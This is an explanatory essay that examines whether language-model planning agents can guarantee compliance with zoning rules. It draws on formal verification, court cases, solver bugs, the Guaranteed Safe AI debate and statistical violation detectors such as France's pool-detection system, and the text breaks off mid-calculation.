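# Can AI planning agents guarantee compliance with zoning rules?

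## Zoning rules, planning agents and the claim of zero violations

Local governments use zoning to divide their land into districts and set rules for what owners may build and do in each one. A planning agent is a computer program, built around a language model, that proposes a land use, site, layout or building design for a given place. Its output is a planning recommendation, which a person or an authority then accepts, changes or refuses. A recommendation that breaks the zoning rules is of little use, so researchers who propose such agents have to explain how the agents will follow them. Yang, Li and Biljecki (2025) claim in *Reasoning Is All You Need for Urban Planning AI* that agents that reason can guarantee that a proposal contains no zoning violations.

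The claim of zero violations appears in a table that compares two kinds of system on nine planning tasks. "Statistical learning" covers models that learn decision patterns from historical data. "Reasoning agents" are language-model systems that write out explicit steps before reaching a decision. Under zoning compliance, the authors mark both kinds as well supported for "Detect likely violations". For "Guarantee zero violations", they mark reasoning agents as well supported and statistical learning as not supported. In the accompanying text, they call zoning rules hard constraints, meaning rules that a proposal must satisfy whatever its other merits. They write that reasoning agents "guarantee zero violations through formal verification".

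Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a design or program satisfies a stated specification. A high test score does not guarantee this, because a system that has judged 99 out of 100 designs correctly may still misjudge the next one.

Yang and colleagues presented this position paper, which argues for a direction of research, at the second Workshop on AI for Urban Planning, held alongside the AAAI 2026 conference on artificial intelligence. They report no experiments, so they did not count an agent's violations of a zoning code or compare an agent with a statistical model on the same proposals. They offer an algorithm and a set of metrics, and ask future researchers to build the test data. The mark in the table is therefore a judgement about what such systems can do rather than a measurement.

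The wording also doesn't make entirely clear what would provide the guarantee. Yang and colleagues define a reasoning agent as a system that writes reasoning steps using language-model techniques, and their introduction credits those techniques with enabling agents to "guarantee regulatory compliance". Yet the formal verification in their design is done by symbolic solvers, separate programs that determine whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. A solver's result is a very different basis for a guarantee than a chain of written reasoning. Yang and colleagues seem aware of this, since they list as an open problem that language models "can generate plausible but invalid reasoning". They also list the problem of putting zoning codes into machine-readable form. The most defensible reading is that the solver would provide the guarantee once those problems were solved, which is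 hard to reconcile with the paper's closing statement that "the technical capabilities now exist".

### What zoning regulates

A zoning ordinance usually consists of maps and text. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, the maps divide the city into districts and the text gives the regulations for each, according to the City of Cambridge's *Zoning* page. To find the rules for a site, one must first identify its district or districts. An overlay district lies on top of another district and replaces, changes or adds to its rules. The City of New York's *Glossary of Zoning Terms* (2021) gives the example of a limited height district, which the city can place over a historic area and which caps buildings at 50 feet in one version. A program that used only the underlying district's rules would check a proposal there against the wrong height limit.

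The most basic rules within a district cover how land may be used, whether for homes, shops, factories or some mixture. In Burbank, California, *Article 6. Residential Uses and Standards* of the municipal code has a table of uses for single-family zones. A single house needs no special permission, a church needs a conditional use permit, and a use not in the table is generally prohibited.

Other rules control the size of a building and its position on the lot. Four terms matter here.

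- **Height** runs from a reference level near the ground up to the roof. In New York the reference is the curb or a plane that the city adjusts for sloping sites, and a few rooftop structures, such as elevator bulkheads, may rise above the limit.
- **A setback** is the minimum distance between the building and a boundary of the lot. New York calls the open strip that results a yard, and often uses "setback" for the stepping back of upper floors. Burbank uses the word for the distance from the boundary, which is the sense here.
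- **Floor area** is the sum of the areas of all the storeys, less whatever the local code excludes. Cities differ on the exclusions, and applicants and officials can disagree about them.
- **Floor area ratio** is floor area divided by the area of the lot. The City of New York gives the case of a 10,000-square-foot lot with a maximum ratio of 1.0, where the building may have at most 10,000 square feet of floor. The ratio does not settle the shape. Two storeys over half the lot use up the same allowance as one storey over all of it.

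Some proposals only have to satisfy rules like these. New York calls a development "as-of-right" if it complies with all applicable zoning regulations and requires no discretionary action from the City Planning Commission or the Board of Standards and Appeals. Most developments in the city are as-of-right, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to automate the check.

The rest depend on an official decision. With a special permit, a public body may modify rules on use, size or parking if it finds that certain conditions are met. A variance gives relief from the rules when unique conditions on a parcel would cause the owner practical difficulty and undue hardship. In New York, the Board of Standards and Appeals may grant one only after a public hearing. So a building that exceeds a numerical limit can still become lawful. A code may also contain discretionary standards, which an official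 must judge, and a building that meets every numerical limit can fail one of these.

A building must also comply with laws other than zoning. *Why Can the City Regulate How I Use My Property?*, from Seattle's Department of Construction and Inspections, distinguishes the city's land use code, which is its zoning law, from its other codes. The land use code governs how people use land and buildings in each zone. Technical codes, including the building, electrical and mechanical codes, set safety standards for structures. Other codes cover grading, stormwater and environmentally critical areas.

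Approval of a single house can involve several sets of rules besides zoning. Kim (2021), a planner for the city of Burbank, wrote an approval letter for a new two-storey house. Its zoning findings cover setbacks, height, floor area ratio and the share of the lot that the building covers. The letter separately records that the project is exempt from review under California's environmental quality law. It also attaches 87 conditions from various city departments, including compliance with the state's building, electrical, plumbing and energy codes. The applicant could submit the plans for the building-code check only after the period for appealing the zoning decision had ended. An agent that guaranteed zero zoning violations would address only the zoning findings, and the house could still have unsafe wiring.

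### What a planning agent is

Software that applies planning rules is older than language models. *Large Language Model Powered Intelligent Urban Agents* (Han, Ning and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, traces rule-based urban systems to the early 1980s and cites an expert system that combined spatial data with planning regulations to help planners assess parcels of land. Such programs did only what their programmers had written down. The newer agents work from ordinary language, which makes them attractive but also makes compliance hard to guarantee.

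A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next in a passage. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people rate as helpful. The trained model can summarise a zoning code, answer questions about it or draft a proposal. But predicting text does not ensure that the model compares a building's height with the legal limit, or that it does so correctly.

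One way to improve a model's answers is to have it work through a problem in steps, written out as a reasoning trace. For a question about floor area, the trace might give the area of the lot, multiply it by the permitted ratio and compare the result with the area of the proposed house. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes "reasoning" systems, which work this way without being prompted, as having become mainstream since the previous edition in January 2025, with substantially better results on hard mathematics, coding and science. But the model produces the trace the same way it produces any other text, and a step in it can be wrong.

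In a tool call, a language model hands part of its work to another program. The model writes a request in a set format, for instance to look up a parcel in a map database or to run a calculation. The surrounding software carries out the request and returns the result as text, which the model reads before it continues. An agent is a language model that works towards a goal in a loop, reading its situation, acting and reading the result. A reasoning agent is a language model that writes intermediate steps and may call tools before it gives a recommendation. Because tool calls are optional under this definition, it covers both an agent that calls a reliable checker and one that merely writes "the design complies".

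A statistical classifier, by contrast, is a model trained on past cases that outputs how likely a violation is in a new case. It need not write out any steps.

Researchers use planning agents for a variety of tasks. Han and colleagues mention PlanGPT, which uses local databases and tools to help draft policy and evaluate zoning. Other researchers have worked on building codes. *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework for code-compliant structural design* (2026) reviews a system by Chen and Bao for reinforced-concrete structures, in which separate agents extract the parameters, analyse the structure and design the reinforcement, and check one another's work.

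*CityPlanner* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent for three tasks at the scale of a city district: assigning land uses to parcels, choosing road segments to add to a network and placing charging stations. Each task has hard constraints, such as a budget or a limit on where a road can run. The agent reads files that describe the area and the constraints, writes a plan and runs a separate program, the evaluator, to check it. If the plan meets every constraint, the evaluator returns a quality score. Otherwise, it returns an error, and the agent can revise the plan and try again.

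One of their comparisons shows how much the tools contribute. The researchers tested a DeepSeek language model, without extra training, under different conditions. When it could reason in text over several turns but could not call tools or run the evaluator, 22% of its land-use plans, 28% of its road plans and 17% of its station plans were feasible. With the files, the evaluator and a routine of building a plan and then improving it, the same model reached 96%, 100% and 98%. The 100% figure supports, at most, a claim of "zero violations" on the test cases for road plans, under the constraints in the benchmark's own files. The experiment did not test whether the agent could find and apply the law of an actual city.

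### An invented lot and house

The lot, rules and house in this example are invented, though they resemble what a suburban code might contain. The lot is 50 feet wide and 100 feet deep, an area of 5,000 square feet. An agent recommends a two-storey house, 28 feet high, with a footprint 38 feet wide and 40 feet deep. Both storeys fill the footprint and count in full, so the floor area is 2 × 38 × 40 = 3,040 square feet. The house stands in the middle of the lot.

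| Rule | What it requires | The proposed house | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Residential | A house | Meets the rule |
| Height | At most 30 feet | 28 feet | Meets the rule |
| Floor area ratio | At most 0.6, or 3,000 square feet | 0.608, or 3,040 square feet | Fails by 40 square feet |
| Front and rear setbacks | At least 20 feet each | 30 feet each | Meets the rule |
| Side setbacks | At least 5 feet each | 6 feet each | Meets the rule |
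| Scale | "Compatible in scale with adjoining houses" | No number to compare | An official must judge |

The house fails one rule, by 40 square feet. The violation would be easy to miss because the drawings look reasonable, the house sits well inside its boundaries, and the ratio passes if it is rounded to one decimal place, 0.6. Making the house six inches narrower, at 37.5 feet, would fix the problem by reducing its area to exactly 3,000 square feet.

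Real codes can be stricter and more complicated. Under Burbank's current rules, a 5,000-square-foot lot can have at most 2,000 square feet of floor area, so the invented house would be far too big there. Burbank's front setback depends on the average for nearby houses on the same block, so a checker would first need measurements of the neighbours' lots. Margins can be narrow in real cases too. The house in the letter from Kim cleared its required front setback by one inch at the closest point.

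The rule about scale differs in kind from the others in the table, and it also has real counterparts. The zoning code of Burlingame, also in California, lists as one purpose of its residential districts that new development be "compatible with the scale, mass, and character" of its neighbourhood. In the Burbank case, the planners used a neighbourhood compatibility checklist to compare the design with the city's guidelines. If the houses on either side of the invented lot are low bungalows, an official could still reject the proposal after the owner has trimmed the 40 square feet.

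## What a guarantee of zero violations would have to mean

Once the owner of the invented lot trims the house to 37.5 feet, it has exactly 3,000 square feet of floor and meets every numerical rule in the table. An agent that recommended this house could claim zero violations. Whether that claim was true would depend on which of at least four things it meant: that nobody has found a violation in the agent's work so far, that the agent's violation rate is below a stated bound, that a proof shows that the proposal meets the rules as coded, or that the proposal complies with the law in force.

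### Four readings of the claim

A clean record is the easiest of these to get and the weakest. Suppose an agent has designed fifty houses and reviewers have found no violations. An agent that broke a rule in 2% of its designs would still have about a 36% chance of passing all fifty reviews, so the record does not show that the true rate is below 2%. The lots may also have been easy, large enough that no house came near the floor area limit.

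A bound on the rate is better because it also covers future designs. Suppose careful testing has shown that the agent breaks a rule in fewer than 1 in 100 designs. The original, oversized house may still be one of those few. The bound describes the agent's designs as a group, so it gives limited assurance to an owner with one lot.

A proof shows that a single design meets the coded rules. For the trimmed house, the proof for the floor area rule is one line: 2 × 37.5 × 40 = 3,000, which is no more than 0.6 × 5,000. Similar lines cover the use, the height and the setbacks. But if the lot is also in an overlay district with a 25-foot height limit, and nobody included the overlay in the coded rules, the proof is still correct but the 28-foot house is unlawful. A variance can also make a house lawful even though it fails the coded rules.

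An apartment tower near Park Avenue in Manhattan shows how expensive this gap can be. A special district limited new buildings there to 19 storeys or 210 feet, whichever was less, up to a line 150 feet east of the avenue. In 1983 the city moved the line to 100 feet for a stretch south of the site. The new zoning map marked the 100 feet but dropped the "150" label from the part that had not changed. The developer assumed the line was at 100 feet everywhere and planned 31 storeys beyond it. The city's Department of Buildings misread the map the same way and issued a permit in November 1985. The following July, after substantial construction, it ordered work above 19 storeys to stop.

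In *Parkview Associates v. City of New York*, Bellacosa (1988) wrote for the state's highest court that the permit had been invalid from the start. The court held that the written boundary prevails where it disagrees with the map, and that the city's mistake did not entitle the developer to keep the extra floors. The developer's lawyer estimated that removing the top 12 storeys would cost $10 million, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Despite N.Y.'s Error, It's Still Too Tall*. A program that applied the boundary as everyone had read it from the map would have approved the tower, and a proof that the tower met the program's rules would have been valid.

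### Five premises

What a planning agent can offer is a conditional guarantee, one that holds only if stated assumptions are true. To get from a successful check on a computer to compliance with the law, the argument needs five of them:

1. The check includes every applicable rule in its current version.
2. The code for each rule has the same meaning as the rule.
3. The facts about the site and the proposal are true.
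4. The checker is sound, meaning that it never approves a proposal that breaks the rules as coded.
5. The version issued is the version checked.

If all five hold and the rules leave nothing for an official to judge, a proposal that passes is lawful. If any one of them fails, there may be a false approval, where a proposal passes but does not comply.

Even a complete set of rules can go out of date, sometimes within weeks. *Matter of GRA V, LLC v Srinivasan* (Buckley, 2008), a New York appeal decision, describes a race between a developer planning a seven-storey building with 63 apartments and residents who wanted the city to rezone the area. The developer obtained a foundation permit on 7 September 2004 and had poured about 85% of the foundation by 28 September. That day the City Council restricted the area to one- and two-family houses, and the buildings department stopped the work a day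 later. A check made when the permit was issued would have used rules that changed three weeks later. The dispute was over whether a developer who has started building may finish under the old rules, which is a separate legal question.

The same project also relied on an inaccurate map. The city required a diagram based on a licensed surveyor's survey, but the developer submitted a commercial map whose publisher did not guarantee its accuracy. The map showed the building next door flush with the street line, when it actually stood one foot nine inches back. The zoning rules barred a new building from standing closer to the street than its neighbour, so the plans broke the rule. Buckley ruled against the developer, but the New York Court of Appeals reversed that ruling in *Matter of GRA V, LLC v Srinivasan* (2009). The measurement was not in doubt, since the developer's own survey had confirmed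 it. An error of inches would matter on the invented lot too. If the lot were actually 49.5 feet wide, its area would be 4,950 square feet and its floor area limit 2,970. The trimmed house would then be 30 square feet too big, even though the proof's arithmetic was correct.

Errors in the code can be just as small. Rounding the floor area ratio to one decimal place lets the original house pass. Writing "less than" where the ordinance has "at most" wrongly rejects the trimmed house, which is annoying for the owner but breaks no law. A second reviewer helps only if they go back to the legal text. In the Park Avenue case, the developer and the city agreed with each other, but both had worked from the map.

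A checker can also be wrong when the rules are coded perfectly. Suppose it uses a solver to search for any way the proposal could break a rule, and approves the proposal if the result is "unsatisfiable", meaning that no such case exists. If that result is wrong, the checker has approved a proposal that can break a rule. Solvers do make this kind of mistake. *Once4All* (2025), which automatically generates test problems for solvers, found four soundness bugs, three in the solver Z3 and one in cvc5. Three of the Z3 bugs it found, not necessarily soundness bugs, had gone unnoticed for over six years.

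*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes a simple problem that the solver Z3 gets wrong in its default configuration. The problem is to find a set that contains 0, takes its members only from 0, 1, 2 and 3, and has four members when combined with itself. The set of all four numbers is a solution, but Z3 reports that none exists. The other Z3 errors in the paper involve integer division under unusual settings, so they probably pose little risk to a checker that only compares lengths and areas. The paper's remedy is to have separate, verified programs check the solver's certificates instead of trusting the solver. Even then, a proof "certifies the solver's reading of the input", which may not be the problem the user meant to pose.

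Finally, the drawing can change after the check. Suppose the owner of the invented lot sees the approved plan and asks for the six inches back to make the kitchen wider, and the agent makes the change. The certificate still covers the 37.5-foot house, but the builder receives drawings of the 38-foot one.

### The design by Yang and colleagues

Yang and colleagues write the planning problem as a formula, in which the agent should

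maximise Σ wᵢ · oᵢ(p), subject to h(p) = True for every h in H.

Here p is the proposal, oᵢ(p) is its score on objective i (such as equity or sustainability), wᵢ is the weight that stakeholders give to that objective, and H is the set of hard constraints. By definition, every solution to this problem satisfies all the constraints in H. But the definition doesn't provide a way to find a solution or recognise one, so the agent's procedure has to ensure compliance.

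Yang and colleagues describe that procedure as a six-phase algorithm. In Phase 1, people supply the constraints and objectives, and the agent analyses the site. In Phase 2, the agent retrieves zoning rules and drafts proposals. In Phase 3, a symbolic checker tests each proposal and removes those that fail. The agent scores the remaining proposals in Phase 4, collects comments on the best one in Phase 5 and settles on a final version in Phase 6.

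Phase 3 is a gate that blocks any recommendation that has not passed the required checks. However, the checker tests proposals only against H, the constraints that people supplied at the start. The zoning rules that the agent retrieves in Phase 2 go to the design step, but the algorithm never adds them to H. If the agent retrieved the 25-foot overlay limit and the design step overlooked it, the checker would compare the house with the ordinary 30-foot limit and approve it. Adding the retrieved rules to H would fix this, once someone had confirmed that they apply and coded them correctly.

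The more serious gap comes after the Phase 3 check. If the reviewers' comments conflict, Phase 6 works out a resolution, calls a step named "Refine" to alter the proposal, and returns the altered version without checking it. The agent returns the version it checked only when the comments don't conflict, so contested proposals are the most likely to miss a final check. Yang and colleagues elsewhere describe their components as working iteratively, and they may well have intended a second check, but the algorithm does not contain one. To fix this, the agent should run the Phase 3 check on the revised proposal and return it only if it passes. Otherwise, the agent should revise it again or go back to the last version that passed. The algorithm also needs an instruction for sites where Phase 3 removes every proposal, because Phase 5 would then have nothing to present.

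The metrics have a related problem, because the "constraint satisfaction rate" depends on how many rules the code has. It is the number of hard constraints a proposal satisfies divided by the total number. At its original width, the invented house meets four of the five coded rules in the table and scores 0.8. If the code had twenty rules and the house broke only that one, it would score 0.95 with the same 40 square feet of excess.

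A "decision quality score" then averages this rate with two others, one for the quality of the reasoning and one for how well the proposal serves planning values. If the three have equal weight and the oversized house scores 0.9 on each of the other two, its total is (0.8 + 0.9 + 0.9) / 3, or 0.87. A lawful one-storey house with equally good reasoning but only 0.6 for planning values gets (1 + 0.9 + 0.6) / 3, or 0.83. The unlawful house scores higher because averaging allows other merits to outweigh a hard constraint.

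Yang and colleagues offer this score for judging final decisions. The algorithm doesn't use it to choose among proposals, which it ranks by planning values after the filter in Phase 3. But a developer who tuned an agent to raise the score would have a reason to tolerate violations. It would be better to fail any final proposal that breaks a rule and compare only the rest on their merits. Yang and colleagues already list a similar measure, the percentage of proposals that violate constraints, and evaluators could apply it to the proposals that the agent actually issues.

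### Many rules, and no answer

An agent can have a high success rate on each rule but a poor one on whole proposals. Suppose an agent judges compliance itself, without a reliable checker. It gets each of 20 rules right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent. The chance that it gets all 20 right is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, so it misjudges at least one rule in nearly one proposal in five. With 87 rules, the number of conditions that Burbank attached to a single house, the chance of getting them all right falls to about 42%. To get all 20 right 99% of the time, the agent would need to get each one right about 99.95% of the time.

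Independence is a strong assumption. If the agent tends to make its errors together, for instance because it has looked up the wrong parcel, the chance of a perfect set could be as high as 99%. If no two errors ever fell on the same proposal, it would be 80%. Some errors will also be false alarms, which waste time but let nothing unlawful through. Software that compares numbers the same way every time removes chance errors from the comparisons, but not from the translation of the rules into code. If a translator renders each of 20 rules correctly with a probability of 99%, again independently, the chance that all 20 are right is still only 82%.

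An agent that never recommends anything is certain never to recommend an unlawful building. The same trade-off between avoiding errors and giving answers applies more generally. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, by Panigrahy and Sharan, defines a system as accurate if it never makes a false claim when it is free to abstain. Under the paper's strict mathematical definitions, a system that is accurate, and that people assume to be accurate, cannot also match or exceed human capability in every case. A program can still work out that 3,040 is more than 3,000, but the result suggests that a perfect record over a wide range of questions will include some refusals.

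*Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) measures the trade-off in language models between avoiding unsupported answers and answering the questions they can. With safeguards that told them to abstain when evidence was lacking, two older models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, never answered when they should have abstained, but they also abstained on 10% of the questions they could have answered. In a separate test of 100 questions, abstaining was always correct, so a program that refused every question would have received full marks.

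A claim of zero violations should be reported with the share of sites for which the agent gave a recommendation. Suppose one agent recommends houses for 40 of 100 lots, and all 40 houses are lawful. Another recommends houses for 95 of the lots, and two of those houses are unlawful. A city that issues permits automatically would probably want the first agent, while an architect who will check every design anyway might prefer the second. It would also help to know how many of the 100 lots could take a lawful house, because the right answer for the rest is to recommend nothing.

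### Guaranteed Safe AI and its critics

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a general form for guarantees of this kind. It argues that developers of high-risk AI should supply a quantitative guarantee, because testers can miss a serious failure and a system that behaved well under test may meet different conditions in use. The guarantee has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces evidence, ideally a proof that others can check, that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

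For zoning, the specification is the coded rules, the world model is the description of the lot and its surroundings, and the verifier is the checker. Under this framework, how the AI system works inside doesn't matter if the verifier can establish that its output satisfies the specification. A planner could therefore accept a proof that a drawing satisfies the coded rules without trusting, or even reading, the agent's reasoning trace.

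Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from 0 to 10. Level 0 gives no quantitative guarantee, level 1 is ad hoc tests, and level 2 is standardised tests. Level 9 is a sound bound on the probability of failure, which means the true probability cannot exceed the stated one. A proof that the probability is zero, "relative to the world model", also belongs at this level. Level 10 adds that the proof must be short enough for people to read and check. A clean record would rank near the bottom of this scale and the one-line proof about floor area at the top. The scale does not cover compliance with the law in force, because that also depends on whether the specification matches the ordinance and the world model matches the site. Specifications have their own scale, from 0 to 7. An agent that reads the zoning text and approves its own design would be roughly at level 2, which covers rules in ordinary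 language that a black-box AI interprets.

In *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, Dickson (2024) makes the engineer's case against the framework, arguing mainly that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. For example, engineers used a verification tool to guarantee that bugs would not make the Perseverance Mars lander's software fail, but the guarantee did not cover a defective transistor, let alone the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes only about 20% of the failure risk to software.

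Dickson also objects that the physical world is hard to bring into a proof. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless would require modelling its effects on a human body, but a leading simulation in 2022 covered only 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. The model would also need measurements of its starting conditions, and mapping a millionth of a human brain took years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Dickson expects AI to help with proofs, but to help with modelling only when it is too late. A buyer who receives a proof about a machine also can't easily check that it describes the machine they were given. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds raises a similar objection about biology and calls the modelling task "wildly past the state of the art".

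Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated part of this. They argue that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and that the guarantee then weakens accordingly. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each of n steps, a proof that a plan complies in the model supports a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ that it complies in the world. This is the same calculation as for the 20 rules. They add that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

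The fullest reply is Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Ammann accepts that no model copies the world perfectly, but argues that a model only needs to be a sound overapproximation, which means that it allows for everything that could really happen, and perhaps more. For example, a model can correctly put a temperature below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature. On this view, showing that a virus cannot infect people would not require simulating a body. It would be enough to show that none of the virus's proteins can get it into a human cell, though this test would also rule out some useful gene therapies. To establish which machine a proof belongs to, Ammann proposes cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware.

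In a comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that useful overapproximations of this kind are feasible, and asked for a demonstration. He also complained that advocates present the approach as suited to "well-understood closed domains" when they argue that it is feasible, but as necessary for current or near-future AI when they argue that it is important. Ammann does limit its scope, and thinks it a poor fit for chatbots and for problems that depend on what individual people do. A commenter on Dickson's post objected that Dickson had attacked the impossible task of proving arbitrary DNA safe, when the actual proposal included narrower tasks, such as making a synthesiser that provably cannot produce certain known pathogens. So far the critics seem to have the stronger argument on the hard cases, but their case against narrow tasks with clear rules is much weaker.

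Dickson's point about AI arriving too late has held up only in part. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme based on these ideas, and it dropped a plan to pay a team to develop specialised AI for the work. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that general models were improving so fast that Dalrymple, then the programme's director, expected them to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. But making proofs easier to produce does not make their premises more accurate. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's thesis of May 2026, that as verification grows, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people must then audit carefully. The thesis also lists as an open challenge how an outside party can know that a proof applies to the system in question.

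### Dimensional rules on a drawing

Guarantees are much easier to give for zoning limits on height, floor area and setbacks than for DNA. The objection about complexity has little force here, because floor area can be calculated from a drawing without modelling any physics or biology. The proposal is already a set of symbols, and checking it against the rule means comparing two numbers, which doesn't require better AI.

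Dickson's demand for accurate starting data does apply, though on a far smaller scale. The checker needs a few measurements of the lot and sometimes of the neighbouring buildings, which a surveyor can supply. Ammann's overapproximation also works well here. Suppose the survey of the invented lot is accurate to within a tenth of a foot in each direction. The smallest lot consistent with the survey measures 49.9 by 99.9 feet, or about 4,985 square feet, and allows 2,991 square feet of floor. A cautious checker would use that limit and reject the trimmed house, which has 3,000. Cutting another two inches from the house's width, to 37 feet 4 inches, would reduce its floor area to about 2,987 square feet, and it would then comply whatever the lot's true dimensions within the survey's margin of error. The owner would lose about 13 square feet, perhaps unnecessarily, but the guarantee would no longer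 depend on an exact survey.

Software can also ensure that the proof applies to the drawing being issued. It can compute a digital fingerprint of the drawing when the drawing is checked, then refuse to issue any file whose fingerprint differs. If someone later asks for a wider kitchen, the revised drawing has to be checked again. The fingerprint can't show whether the building matches the drawing, so once the builder pours the foundation, someone has to measure it on site.

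The rule that the house be "compatible in scale with adjoining houses", by contrast, is vague. People can disagree about whether a borderline house is compatible, and a more accurate survey would not settle the disagreement. Dalrymple and colleagues call "harm" a vague predicate for the same reason, because people disagree in borderline cases about whether someone has come to harm.

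## Statistical classifiers that flag likely violations

Yang and colleagues are right that a statistical classifier can flag likely violations but cannot guarantee there are none. They are less convincing when they treat reasoning agents as a different case.

### From past cases to a flag

To build a classifier, a city would start with applications that officials have already decided. Developers would describe each one with numbers, such as lot area, height, floor area and the distance to each boundary, and label it "violation" or "compliant". A training program then adjusts the classifier until it gives high scores to most violations and low scores to most compliant applications. The classifier gives each new proposal a score between 0 and 1, and the software flags those that score at or above a threshold, which someone has to choose.

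No one gives the classifier the rule, so it may learn that large houses on small lots tend to be violations without ever dividing floor area by lot area. The invented house that exceeds its limit by 40 square feet resembles many lawful houses and could easily get a low score. The classifier also picks up officials' mistakes from its training data. In early 1986, the tower near Park Avenue would have been labeled lawful in that data.

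Suppose a city tests its classifier on 1,000 proposals, of which 100 break a rule. The classifier catches 95 of the 100, so its recall for violations is 95%. It also wrongly flags 90 of the 900 lawful proposals, or 10%. In total it flags 185 proposals and passes 815, including the 5 violations it missed. Those 5 are only about 0.6% of the proposals that pass, but the city can't tell from the classifier's output which ones they are.

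A flag is much less reliable than a pass here, since 90 of the 185 flagged proposals are lawful. The classifier's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is therefore 51%. Precision depends on how common violations are. If only 20 of the 1,000 proposals broke a rule, the same classifier would catch 19 of them but also flag 98 lawful ones, so about five in six flags would be false alarms. Overall accuracy is even less informative. The classifier judges 90.5% of the original 1,000 proposals correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would score 90%.

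The city can catch more violations by lowering the threshold, but this also produces more false alarms. The first three thresholds in this table, and their results, are invented.

| Threshold | Violations caught, of 100 | Lawful proposals flagged, of 900 | Total flagged | Violations among proposals passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 80 | 27 | 107 | 20 of 893 |
| 0.4 | 95 | 90 | 185 | 5 of 815 |
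| 0.1 | 99 | 360 | 459 | 1 of 541 |
| 0 | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | None, because none pass |

The city could also set the threshold at the lowest score among the 100 violations, say 0.05. The classifier would then catch every violation in this test and still pass some proposals. But next month's violation might score 0.04. The test scores do not rule out a violation at any score, so only a threshold that flags every proposal can guarantee in advance that no violation will be missed. A classifier could happen to learn the rule exactly, and would then miss nothing at a suitable threshold. To know that it had, someone would have to use formal verification to analyse the classifier itself and prove that it matches the rule.

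### Pools, sheds and satellite images

France uses a detector of this kind, Foncier innovant ("innovative land"), nationwide to search aerial photographs for swimming pools and buildings that owners have not declared for property tax. It doesn't enforce zoning, but it has the same trade-off between misses and false alarms.

A 2024 report by the Sénat, the upper house of the French parliament, describes how the tax authority, the DGFiP, uses software to find undeclared structures in photographs. A neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, assigns each pixel to a class such as building or water. The software turns the pixels into outlines and compares them with the land register and with records such as building permits. An official then checks every apparent discrepancy. If it is real, the DGFiP asks the owner to declare the structure. The DGFiP had promised in 2022 that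 an official would analyse the results before it contacted any owner.

The pilot covered nine French départements and found more than 20,000 undeclared pools, worth about €10 million in tax. The authority then extended the search to the rest of mainland France and had contacted more than 120,000 owners by June 2023, according to a 2025 report by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament.

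The officials' check matters because the tax authority told the Assemblée that more than 60% of the automatic detections are false positives. The software mistakes farm tarpaulins and solar panels for pools or roofs, and it sometimes assigns a pool to a neighbour whose house is closer. If the same rate applied to the first national campaign, officials would have rejected about 180,000 detections to identify those 120,000 owners. The authority chose this setting deliberately, explaining that one with fewer false positives would have missed untaxed properties, which would have been unfair to owners who pay.

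The false-positive rate does not show how many pools the software misses. Officials would have to inspect a random sample of unflagged properties to estimate that number, and the Assemblée's report gives no such estimate. The software misses some pools because the national mapping agency photographs each area only once every three years, so a pool dug the week after the aircraft passes may go unnoticed for most of that time.

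The authority has since moved on to undeclared buildings. It began searching a third of the départements in 2024 and planned to reach the last third in 2026. In November 2026, Boursorama's *Après les piscines, le fisc s'attaque aux abris de jardin non déclarés* (2026) reported that owners of garden sheds and verandas could soon receive letters too.

Even a correct detection does not settle the legal question. A French pool is taxable if it is fixed to the ground and nobody could move it without demolishing it, and the Assemblée's report notes that officials often have to discuss this with the owner. Zoning questions can be even harder to answer from aerial photographs. The photographs have a resolution of 25 centimetres, or about ten inches, which is too coarse to verify the one inch by which the house in Burbank cleared its front setback.

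Researchers have built detectors aimed more directly at illegal construction. *How Does Urban Context Relate to Residential Building Health?* (2026) lists one that uses satellite images and another that uses cameras on high towers. But an image shows only that something has changed on the ground, which is the central caution in *Monitoring Unplanned Construction Using Satellite Change Detection*, a feasibility study by Kashyap and Wasu (2026). To judge whether a new building is lawful, an authority also needs the zoning boundaries, plans and permits that applied at the time. Some places have no plan to check against; the study cites a 2021 government report that 65% of India's 7,933 urban settlements had no master plan.

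Kashyap and Wasu trained a small detector on an ordinary processor in 25 minutes. On a standard set of 2,048 image pairs, it found 78.5% of the pixels where a building had changed, and 72.6% of the pixels it marked were correct. Larger published models do considerably better on the same benchmark. In a separate experiment, a classifier labeled small patches of land as changed or unchanged. Its accuracy was 83% across all patches, 94% on the half it was most confident about, and 99.7% on the most confident tenth. Kashyap and Wasu warn that they did not record what those confident patches contained. If nearly all of them were unchanged, the 99.7% would be weak evidence that the classifier can find new buildings.

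Kashyap and Wasu also ran the patch classifier on 48 patches from the Indian city of Agra, 7 of which had changed. It classified 85.4% of the patches correctly, but a program that never reported a change would have done equally well, because 41 of the 48 had not changed. The published figures imply that the classifier found 3 of the 7 changed patches and raised 3 false alarms. The sample is far too small to support conclusions about Indian cities, as they acknowledge, but it shows why a city should ask for a detector's recall on violations, not just its accuracy, before buying it.

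### What a clean test can establish

Statistics can provide a guarantee of a limited kind, an upper bound on how often a system fails. Suppose a city takes a random sample of the proposals that its system has passed, and experts find no violations among them. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent cases all turn out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

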